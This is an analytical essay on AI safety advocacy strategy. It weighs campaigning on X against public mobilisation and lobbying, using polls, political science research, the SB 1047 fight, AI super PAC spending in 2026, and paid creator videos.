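Activists are also more likely to write up successful outings. PauseAI's *Flyering Guide* includes a story by Nathan Metzger, an introvert who felt physically ill at the thought of approaching strangers, under the heading "You can do this!" The guide is meant to encourage volunteers, so PauseAI has little reason to include stories from people who tried flyering once and gave up.

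Knocking on doors is better because residents don't choose whether a canvasser comes to their street, though they can still decide not to answer. For *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI*, the canvasser deliberately went to poorer and less dense neighborhoods, but still suspected that the wealthier residents of each were overrepresented. A commenter pointed out that survey designers already study these problems.

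Protests select people even more strongly. At what its organizers called the largest AI safety protest in US history, virtually everyone came because they knew someone else who was going, according to *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*. Most already seemed to think that AI was quite likely to kill everyone.

Activists set up stalls and hold protests to win people over, not to measure opinion, so their conversations don't need to be representative unless they cite them as evidence of what the public thinks. The interviewer who cycled to Berkeley drew conclusions about the American public from such conversations, and a reader called the results some of the best data available on public opinion about AI. These conversations are useful for learning how people explain their views, which a yes-or-no question can't reveal, but they are no better than X for learning how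 many people hold those views.

Activists also choose which polls to cite. Elmore told Shapira that PauseAI US has 60% to 80% support, depending on which part of its platform the pollster asks about. Some polls support this, but support for a halt was much lower when Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown as an option. The AI Policy Institute's stated aims include showing that the public has valid concerns about AI. In its 2023 poll, it told voters that effective accelerationists want to do "everything possible" to speed up AI, then found that 65% viewed them unfavorably and 13% favorably. A gentler description might have produced a less unfavorable result.

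In the activists' defense, pollsters with no stake in a pause also find that large majorities want AI development to slow down. Activists exaggerate how many people want to stop it by quoting selectively, but they are right about which side is larger.

### Campaigning on the site they distrust

Elmore distrusts X but still uses it. Much of her interview with Shapira was about her public quarrels there, and she admitted that she got "too heated up" and was trying to stay away. She had stopped accepting replies to her posts, though people could still quote them, because dealing with replies had begun to feel like teaching preschool and having to pat every child on the head.

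Elmore can use X to reach people at AI companies without believing that it represents voters. She said that her posts about them were partly meant to make them examine their own motives. X is a sensible place for this if, as Trazzi argued, AI company staff care what people on X think of them.

However, her quarrels may have given her a distorted impression of X itself. People who respond to a campaigner's posts are more likely than most users to feel strongly about the campaign, and someone who argues with AI insiders every week will mostly hear from them and their friends. She would rarely hear from the average American user of X, who posts almost nothing.

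X can mislead people about the activists too. A participant in PauseAI's conference found the group's strategy and message more reasonable than online discussion had suggested, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*.

### The case that X is informative

People who take X more seriously can argue that its users know things about AI that most people don't know yet, so their opinions today might be the public's opinions in two years. The interviews between Chicago and Berkeley support the premise that most people know less, because hardly anyone interviewed had a paid AI account or had heard of the latest test results.

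The conclusion is harder to defend. Far more Americans use AI now than in 2023, but Pew's surveys show no drop in concern about it. If knowing more about AI made people think like the experts, concern should have fallen. X may still show early which *subjects* the public will come to care about, as Reddit did with emotional attachment to chatbots.

X could be a better guide to what informed people will think next, but only if they still change their minds. Ruthenis thought that almost all of them had stopped doing so, and that no evidence short of a catastrophe would move them. One commenter disagreed, and wrote that AI researchers in particular revise their views all the time. Ruthenis's post listed Elon Musk among the people in power who would never change their minds, but in September 2026 Musk endorsed Dario Amodei's call for the leading companies to cooperate on slowing down. That doesn't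 prove Musk changed his mind, since he had also signed the 2023 letter.

The evidence for X is strongest as a guide to what politicians and journalists are hearing. A campaigner who ignored X in the week of Coxon's resignation would have been right that most voters hadn't changed their minds, but would have missed how quickly politicians responded. Elmore has since moved from San Francisco to Washington, where PauseAI US focuses on getting constituents to speak directly to their representatives.

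## Should advocates address online elites or the mass public?

PauseAI US tries to influence Congress through voters. Many other people who worry about AI would rather talk directly to legislators, or to the researchers, executives and journalists who argue about AI on X. Campaigners call seeking change through officials, experts and company staff the inside game, and seeking it through public pressure the outside game.

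X is better for influencing AI companies and policymakers than for persuading the public. A post can reach an AI company's chief scientist and a senator's aide, but most Americans will never see it. Advocates disagree about whether to try to reach the public, and those who want to have to use other channels.

### The case for going to the public

Holly Elmore argued in 2023, a few months after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, that the AI safety field had neglected public advocacy largely by historical accident. The field grew up when most people would have dismissed dangerous AI as science fiction, so its members learned to work quietly.

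Elmore took animal welfare activism as her model. The Humane League, an animal charity, persuades food companies to treat animals better, but it also holds protests. More radical activists break into factory farms at night and film what they find. A company facing all of them has good reason to make a deal with the most moderate. She expected AI companies to behave the same way. Groups that test AI models for danger depend on the companies for access, and a company that feared public anger would find it harder to turn them away.

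She chose a pause as the demand because it is short and hard to misread. "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything, and "align AI" has to be explained first. A pause also shifts the burden of proof from everyone else to the companies, which would have to show that their systems are safe.

Social Change Lab came to a similar view in a report on social movements. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes its verdict that most advocacy on AI had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, pointed to Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the roadblocks, but Social Change Lab credits them with making insulation a much bigger issue, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy. Rogers added that violence by a few radicals can discredit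 everyone who shares their cause.

Transformer, by contrast, argued in a 2026 article that the AI safety movement needs ordinary people. It said advocates will never have as much money as the AI industry, but companies also depend on customers, workers, investors and voters. John Sherman, a former video producer who now campaigns on AI risk, imagines a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data center is going up behind the neighborhood school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. Sherman is most concerned about extinction, but he would start with what already bothers this family and take "side roads" to that subject.

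His plan works only if people who join because of everyday concerns also come to care about extinction risk. The experiments described earlier support the first step, since messages about jobs and children moved people more than messages about extinction did. But most voters who worried about data centers were worried about things like electricity bills and water. A coalition could win cheaper power and safer chatbots for teenagers, then disband without addressing extinction risk.

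Some advocates think the risk is worth taking because the alternative is hopeless. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* compares the best law that could pass under today's politics to a spiderweb in the path of a Boeing 747. On this view, campaigners should first make a pause politically thinkable, even if governments eventually choose something else.

### The case for persuading the people in charge

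Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that a mass movement would do more harm than good. Much of his case rests on how quickly the subject changes. If a movement had formed around a halt at the level of GPT-4, or around a rule for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, its demand would have been close to unworkable by 2025. A small group of experts can drop an outdated demand in a week, but members of a movement may feel betrayed if their movement does the same.

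Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. There is no similar way to measure a fall in extinction risk from AI. Leicht thinks some apparent wins might make things worse, such as a company that stops releasing its most advanced models but keeps using them internally.

An indefinite pause partly avoids this objection because it doesn't name a model or an amount of computing power. But someone eventually has to specify which systems the pause covers, and the same objection then applies.

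Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement. Hardly anyone joins a crowd because of technical arguments about loss of control, so organizers would have to recruit people angry about jobs, the environment or big technology companies. Those people would bring their own proposals, many of them easier to explain.

Leicht argues that organizing the public can make its support less influential. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI, after Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn had joined the opposition from the right. Leicht thinks this worked because the opposition looked spontaneous. In his view, senators care little about 5,000 voters unless those voters suggest that millions more agree, and they wouldn't suggest that if AI safety donors had paid to organize them.

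He would prefer groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as artists or workers. His example is Encode, a youth organization that made progress by backing legislation against sexual images of children.

Some of this has since happened. David Sacks, formerly the White House official in charge of AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, and the investor Marc Andreessen complained of "unaccountable dark money". In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack, but a senior OpenAI executive blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Leicht had predicted this kind of guilt by association.

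Evidence of damage is harder to find. A second attempt in Congress to override state AI laws failed in December 2025, Transformer reported, although President Trump then signed an executive order against such laws. Public concern about AI hardly changed in Pew's surveys between mid-2025 and mid-2026. There's little sign that the public cares that opponents have called the movement fake and dangerous.

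*Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also favors talking to officials and experts. Its most developed reason is that a public campaign could lead one party to favor AI safety and another to oppose it. Advocates would then find it harder to work with the opposing party, and the debate would become less rational. But the essay's author concedes that AI was already becoming partisan without a mass campaign, and suggests that politicians may take sides as soon as "a few nerds" argue about something on X. If so, advocates would have to stay off X as well as avoid public campaigns to keep the issue out of party politics.

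The essay also gives reasons to doubt that the public will care before AI has done severe harm. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that pandemics vary in severity, so the world is likely to suffer a bad one before the worst one. With AI, there might be no smaller disaster first to serve as a warning. Lobbying policymakers is also quicker than changing the minds of millions, which matters if dangerous AI is only a few years away.

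### Doing both at once

Some organizations address both elites and the public. ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against superintelligence, briefs members of Parliament and asks them to support binding rules on the most powerful systems. More than 100 British parliamentarians had backed such rules by December 2025. ControlAI also pays popular YouTube presenters to talk about the danger.

Briefing legislators and campaigning to the public can reinforce each other. If a legislator briefed on extinction risk asks whether voters care, ControlAI can point to polls, viewing figures and letters. A voter frightened by a video can write to a legislator who has already heard the argument. Saskia Bricmont told PauseAI in Brussels that she agreed with its stance but wanted more public support, which suggests that some politicians need both the argument and public backing.

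Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, sees the British campaign against the slave trade as a hopeful precedent. The campaign's founders included former slaves, members of Parliament, lawyers and clergy, and they lobbied legislators while building popular support. They formed their committee in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. A campaign that takes 20 years would be too slow for people who expect superintelligence within ten.

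### When do politicians do what most people want?

Both sides make assumptions about how public opinion affects policy, and political scientists have tested several of them on other issues. For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the US government made each change within four years. Once they accounted for the wishes of richer Americans and organized interest groups, the opinions of average citizens had almost no effect. Even when 80% of the public favored a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

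Critics replied that the rich and the middle class usually want the same thing. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. On those, the rich got their way only slightly more often than the middle class, 53% of the time compared with 47%.

This dispute about income matters less for AI risk than for taxes, because income made little difference to fear of extinction in YouGov's survey. But the critics' point doesn't affect the finding about interest groups, and AI companies are a rich, organized interest group. Public support also doesn't guarantee a law. If AI follows the historical pattern behind the 43% figure, even a policy as popular as independent safety standards has only about an even chance of becoming law within four years.

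State governments don't do much better. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated support for 39 policies in each of the 50 states and compared it with state law. More support made a policy more likely, but the law matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. It matched more often on issues the public paid attention to. This is good evidence for campaigning to raise public attention and not just support, which is already high.

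In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of the rules on hostile corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, Pepper Culpepper explains why public attention should matter. When voters ignored takeovers, managers tended to get the rules they wanted, because they knew more about the subject than politicians did and had easy access to those politicians. When voters took notice, politicians had a reason to defy business, and managers' expertise and access counted for less. Trippenbach and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI and expect American policy to favor the industry unless many people mobilize against it. They note that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until reports in August 2025 of suicides linked to chatbots.

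The LessWrong essay offers two apparent counterexamples, asteroids and biological weapons. Officials manage both risks fairly well without any popular demand. But tracking asteroids doesn't cost any industry money. Quiet politics can work for safety advocates when nobody powerful opposes them, and the AI industry is powerful. Export controls on AI chips are a better example for the essay, since they cost Nvidia sales and few voters had asked for them. Fear of China probably made pressure from voters unnecessary.

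Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) is relevant to the fear of polarization. Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people to test whether voters choose politicians who share their views or adopt the views of politicians they already like, and mostly found the second. During the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush and Al Gore argued about investing Social Security money in the stock market. Voters who learned where the candidates stood tended to move towards the position of the one they already supported.

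Elmore worried about something like this in 2023. She wrote that if Trump announced he wanted to "Pause AI", the phrase would become useless overnight because his opponents would start to dislike it. Lenz's theory could also explain why fear of extinction rose among liberals but not conservatives in YouGov's surveys, since Trump dismisses the danger. But liberals may instead have paid more attention to AI.

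If Lenz is right, persuading elites is partly a way of persuading the public. Ted Cruz's warning about AI in September 2026 could do more to persuade Texas Republicans than a large advertising campaign. An advocate who wanted to reach conservative voters might sensibly spend the whole budget on persuading a few conservative politicians. But a quiet strategy would also be fragile, because one speech by a party leader could turn millions of voters against a policy they had never thought about.

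### What the inside game has won

The inside game has produced most of the concrete gains so far, and several of them didn't last.

| Gain | What happened next |
|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order on AI, October 2023 | President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| Britain's AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Survived a change of government in 2024 and became the AI Security Institute |
| The European Union's AI Act, 2024 | The EU moved to weaken and delay parts of it |
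| California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
| California's SB 53, a narrower law | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its whole text with language from SB 53 |

Whether each gain lasted has depended largely on its form. A new president can cancel an executive order with a signature. Undoing a law requires passing another law, which the European Union has found slow. A Conservative government created the British institute, and a Labour government kept it without any mass movement to defend it. The institute tests AI models and advises ministers but can't stop companies from releasing them, which may be why nobody fought very hard to close it.

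Advocates inside AI companies have also persuaded them to spend computing power on safety research. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US thinks such gains can mislead people. He compares AI companies to Exxon and complains that some people in AI safety still sort the companies into good guys and bad guys when all are in the same race.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is the best case for comparing polls and opinion on X with an actual decision. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued if a model caused a catastrophe.

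Both sides of the debate over SB 1047 cited polls. The AI Policy Institute found 70% support for the bill among Californians in August 2024. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% in favor and 46% against. The Chamber's pollster had told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency, could fine small startups tens of millions of dollars and might drive jobs out of California. A voter who had never heard of the bill could easily have supported it in one poll and opposed it in the other.

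People who work in AI fought over the bill on X for months. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked it, and many AI safety researchers defended it. Elon Musk posted in late August that it was a tough call but California should probably pass the bill. A reader of these posts would have learned that technologists with large followings disagreed bitterly, but almost nothing about what Californians thought.

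The legislature passed the bill by a wide margin. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, saying that it could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He may have been sincere, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress from his own party had also urged him to veto it, and he had little reason to think that many voters would punish him for it.

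The more favorable polls on SB 1047 predicted the legislature's vote but not the governor's veto. Opinion on X predicted the outcome no better, but it showed where the opposition would come from. Campaigners had a harder time winning over the governor than the public, and the companies had better access to him.

The next year Newsom signed SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Advocates who favor persuading elites can count that as a success, since people who had lost on SB 1047 returned with a bill the governor would accept, though those who favor mobilizing the public can point out how much the bill's supporters had to give up.

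### The super PACs

The 2026 elections were a test of what happens when the AI industry tries to shape policy in public. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and wanted light national rules that would override state laws. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million. A rival network, Public First, had significant backing from Anthropic and wanted stronger safeguards.

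The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI super PACs in Texas were running ads that didn't mention AI. Culpepper's theory would predict this from a group whose position is unpopular, because such a group wants to elect friendly legislators without making voters think about the subject.

Leading the Future abandoned this discretion when it opposed Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. He lost the June primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, was also a critic of the industry who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centers.

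Leading the Future's attack on Bores may even have helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the group got involved, and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is on Bores's side, and Public First's roughly $15 million must have helped too. The same week, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia won a state senate primary after attacking super PAC money and defying White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill.

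Leading the Future's record looks much better. By a midsummer count on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won their primaries and only one had lost. But a super PAC can build a good record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI groups copied. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

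Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races, most of it before November. Shortly before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest amount spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won.

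The 2026 midterm results are weak evidence that AI money hurt the candidates it supported. By the morning after the election, the side that crypto and AI super PACs favored had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), but crypto supplied most of that money. Democrats also won control of Congress on election night, and most Republicans in close races lost whoever had paid for their ads, including Republicans whom Public First supported. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gives data centers some of the credit for the Democrats' win. However, Axios had judged in July, in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), that AI alone wasn't clearly deciding races, and the surveys of voters' priorities give little reason to think that this changed by November.

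The industry lost some of its power to frighten legislators. White points out that a super PAC gets much of its influence from their fear that it will spend against them. In 2025, a member of Congress considering an AI safety bill had to imagine what $100 million could do. By the end of 2026, that member knew that Bores had nearly won and that Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

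### Reaching people away from X

AI safety groups have begun paying for videos on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, which reach people who don't read arguments on X. ControlAI probably does so because these videos can get far more views than its own. All the videos on its YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 got just over 8,000 views in total, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration with an established YouTuber got 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million.

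Hank Green, who presents SciShow, accepted ControlAI's money but didn't fully agree with its message. He said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, though he wanted his viewers to hear a range of opinions. His independence probably makes him more convincing to people who distrust campaigners, but it also means ControlAI can't control what its most popular partner says later.

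Other groups train new presenters. The Frame Fellowship chose 11 creators from more than 150 applicants and brought them to San Francisco for eight weeks from January to March 2026. The creators had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, the organizers' own account, reports that the creators made more than 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views. That is about 27,000 views each on average, though in such cases a few hits usually account for most of the total.

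In July 2026 nearly 60 creators moved into a converted hotel in Berkeley for a looser program called Plz Don't Kill Us. They lived there free but had to post one short video every day or leave. The organizers insisted that the videos didn't have to be about AI, because they wanted audiences to trust the creators later. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that the most viewed video was about a woman who had texted her ex-boyfriend. Most of the creators never had a hit. One fellow's TikTok about misinformation on data centers and water got more than 6 million views.

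The organizers also said that fellows were free to argue against extinction risk. Celia Ford, the reporter, watched hundreds of the videos and didn't see one that did. The fellows lived with the organizers for a month and liked them, so nobody had to make them agree. One mentor suspected that the program could only reach people who already agreed with its founders, because it offered no villain and no moral argument that the left or the right would recognize.

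### What does a view buy?

*How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* is the most serious attempt to work out whether videos are worth the money. It scores each channel like this:

score = minutes watched × audience × clarity × message ÷ cost

The "audience" score is higher if the viewers are influential. The "clarity" score rates how well a video conveys an important idea, relative to the videos of Robert Miles, the best-known AI safety YouTuber. The "message" score runs from −1 to 1, depending on how much the scorer agrees with the video's message. Good channels got about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Promoting an existing video through YouTube ads would get about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

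Much of the estimated advantage of Miles's channel over advertising comes from the adjustments. The channel had cost an estimated $1 million over ten years, and people had watched it for about 32 million minutes. That is 32 minutes per dollar, four times what advertising buys. Applying the estimate's audience weight of 12 raises his advantage to nearly fifty times. That weight isn't absurd, since three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos, but another person could reasonably have chosen 3.

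The raw data are uncertain too. One creator replied that the estimate had undercounted his short videos' viewing time by a factor of ten and overstated his costs. His own figures raised his score from 18 to 389. The estimate's author stood by the higher costs because unpaid work still takes someone's time.

TikTok may be cheaper per view than advertisements. The funding proposal *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel* set a best-case target of about $4 per 1,000 views, compared with $5 to $15 for advertisements. But a TikTok view can last a few seconds, so cost per view is a poor measure of how much anyone learned.

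Percy, a commenter on the YouTube estimate, objected that it measured cost and viewing time but not effectiveness. The objection is correct, and it also applies to the view counts for the fellowships, because none of these figures shows how many viewers changed their minds. A funder could measure this by showing one of the videos to a random half of a sample, asking everyone about AI a month later, and dividing the cost by the number of people who had changed their minds. Social Change Lab's British trial did something close to this with written messages.

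Some people in AI safety have the more practical complaint that the videos seldom end with a political request. AI in Context, a channel with millions of views, mostly invites viewers to sign up for a newsletter, and Plz Don't Kill Us didn't ask its fellows to request anything of viewers. ControlAI's website does help people write to their legislators, though, and some Frame fellows built tools for contacting politicians. But a typical video leaves viewers frightened with nothing to do about it, and they will probably go on to watch another video.

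Viewers tend to stop watching when a presenter starts to sound like they're campaigning, so creators have a good reason to leave the request out of most videos. That reason is weaker when applied to every video, especially before an election or a vote in Congress, when a few thousand calls might matter.

### When does each strategy look better?

Whom advocates should address depends largely on who can make the decision. If a chief executive can delay a dangerous model, the people to persuade are that executive and the staff the company most needs to keep, and X is a good place to find them. A thousand worried voters would have little effect on that decision in the short term. If Congress has to pass a law that the largest AI companies oppose, private persuasion will probably fail unless legislators also think voters are paying attention.

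Lobbying insiders is faster than mobilizing the public, though by less than is assumed in the LessWrong essay. Building a movement from nothing takes years, but most Americans already want AI to slow down, and 99 senators voted to protect state AI laws without anyone having to build a movement first. Public pressure is also more useful for blocking changes than for winning them. Gilens and Page found that the American system resists change even when most people want it, which helps campaigners defending an existing law and hurts those who want a pause. Someone who expects superintelligence in three years and thinks only a new federal law can prevent disaster has no comfortable option, because lobbying may not be strong enough and public pressure, even if it is, may come too late.

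Advocates who need a policy to last should focus most on winning support from both parties. Lobbying one administration can produce an executive order within months, but the next administration can cancel it on its first day. Mass support helps a policy last only if it comes from both parties, because a policy backed by one party is at risk whenever the other wins. A treaty for a global pause would need both parties even to pass. The US Constitution requires approval by two thirds of the senators present, or 67 votes if all 100 voted, so a campaign that had won over every Democrat in the country but no Republicans would still fail.
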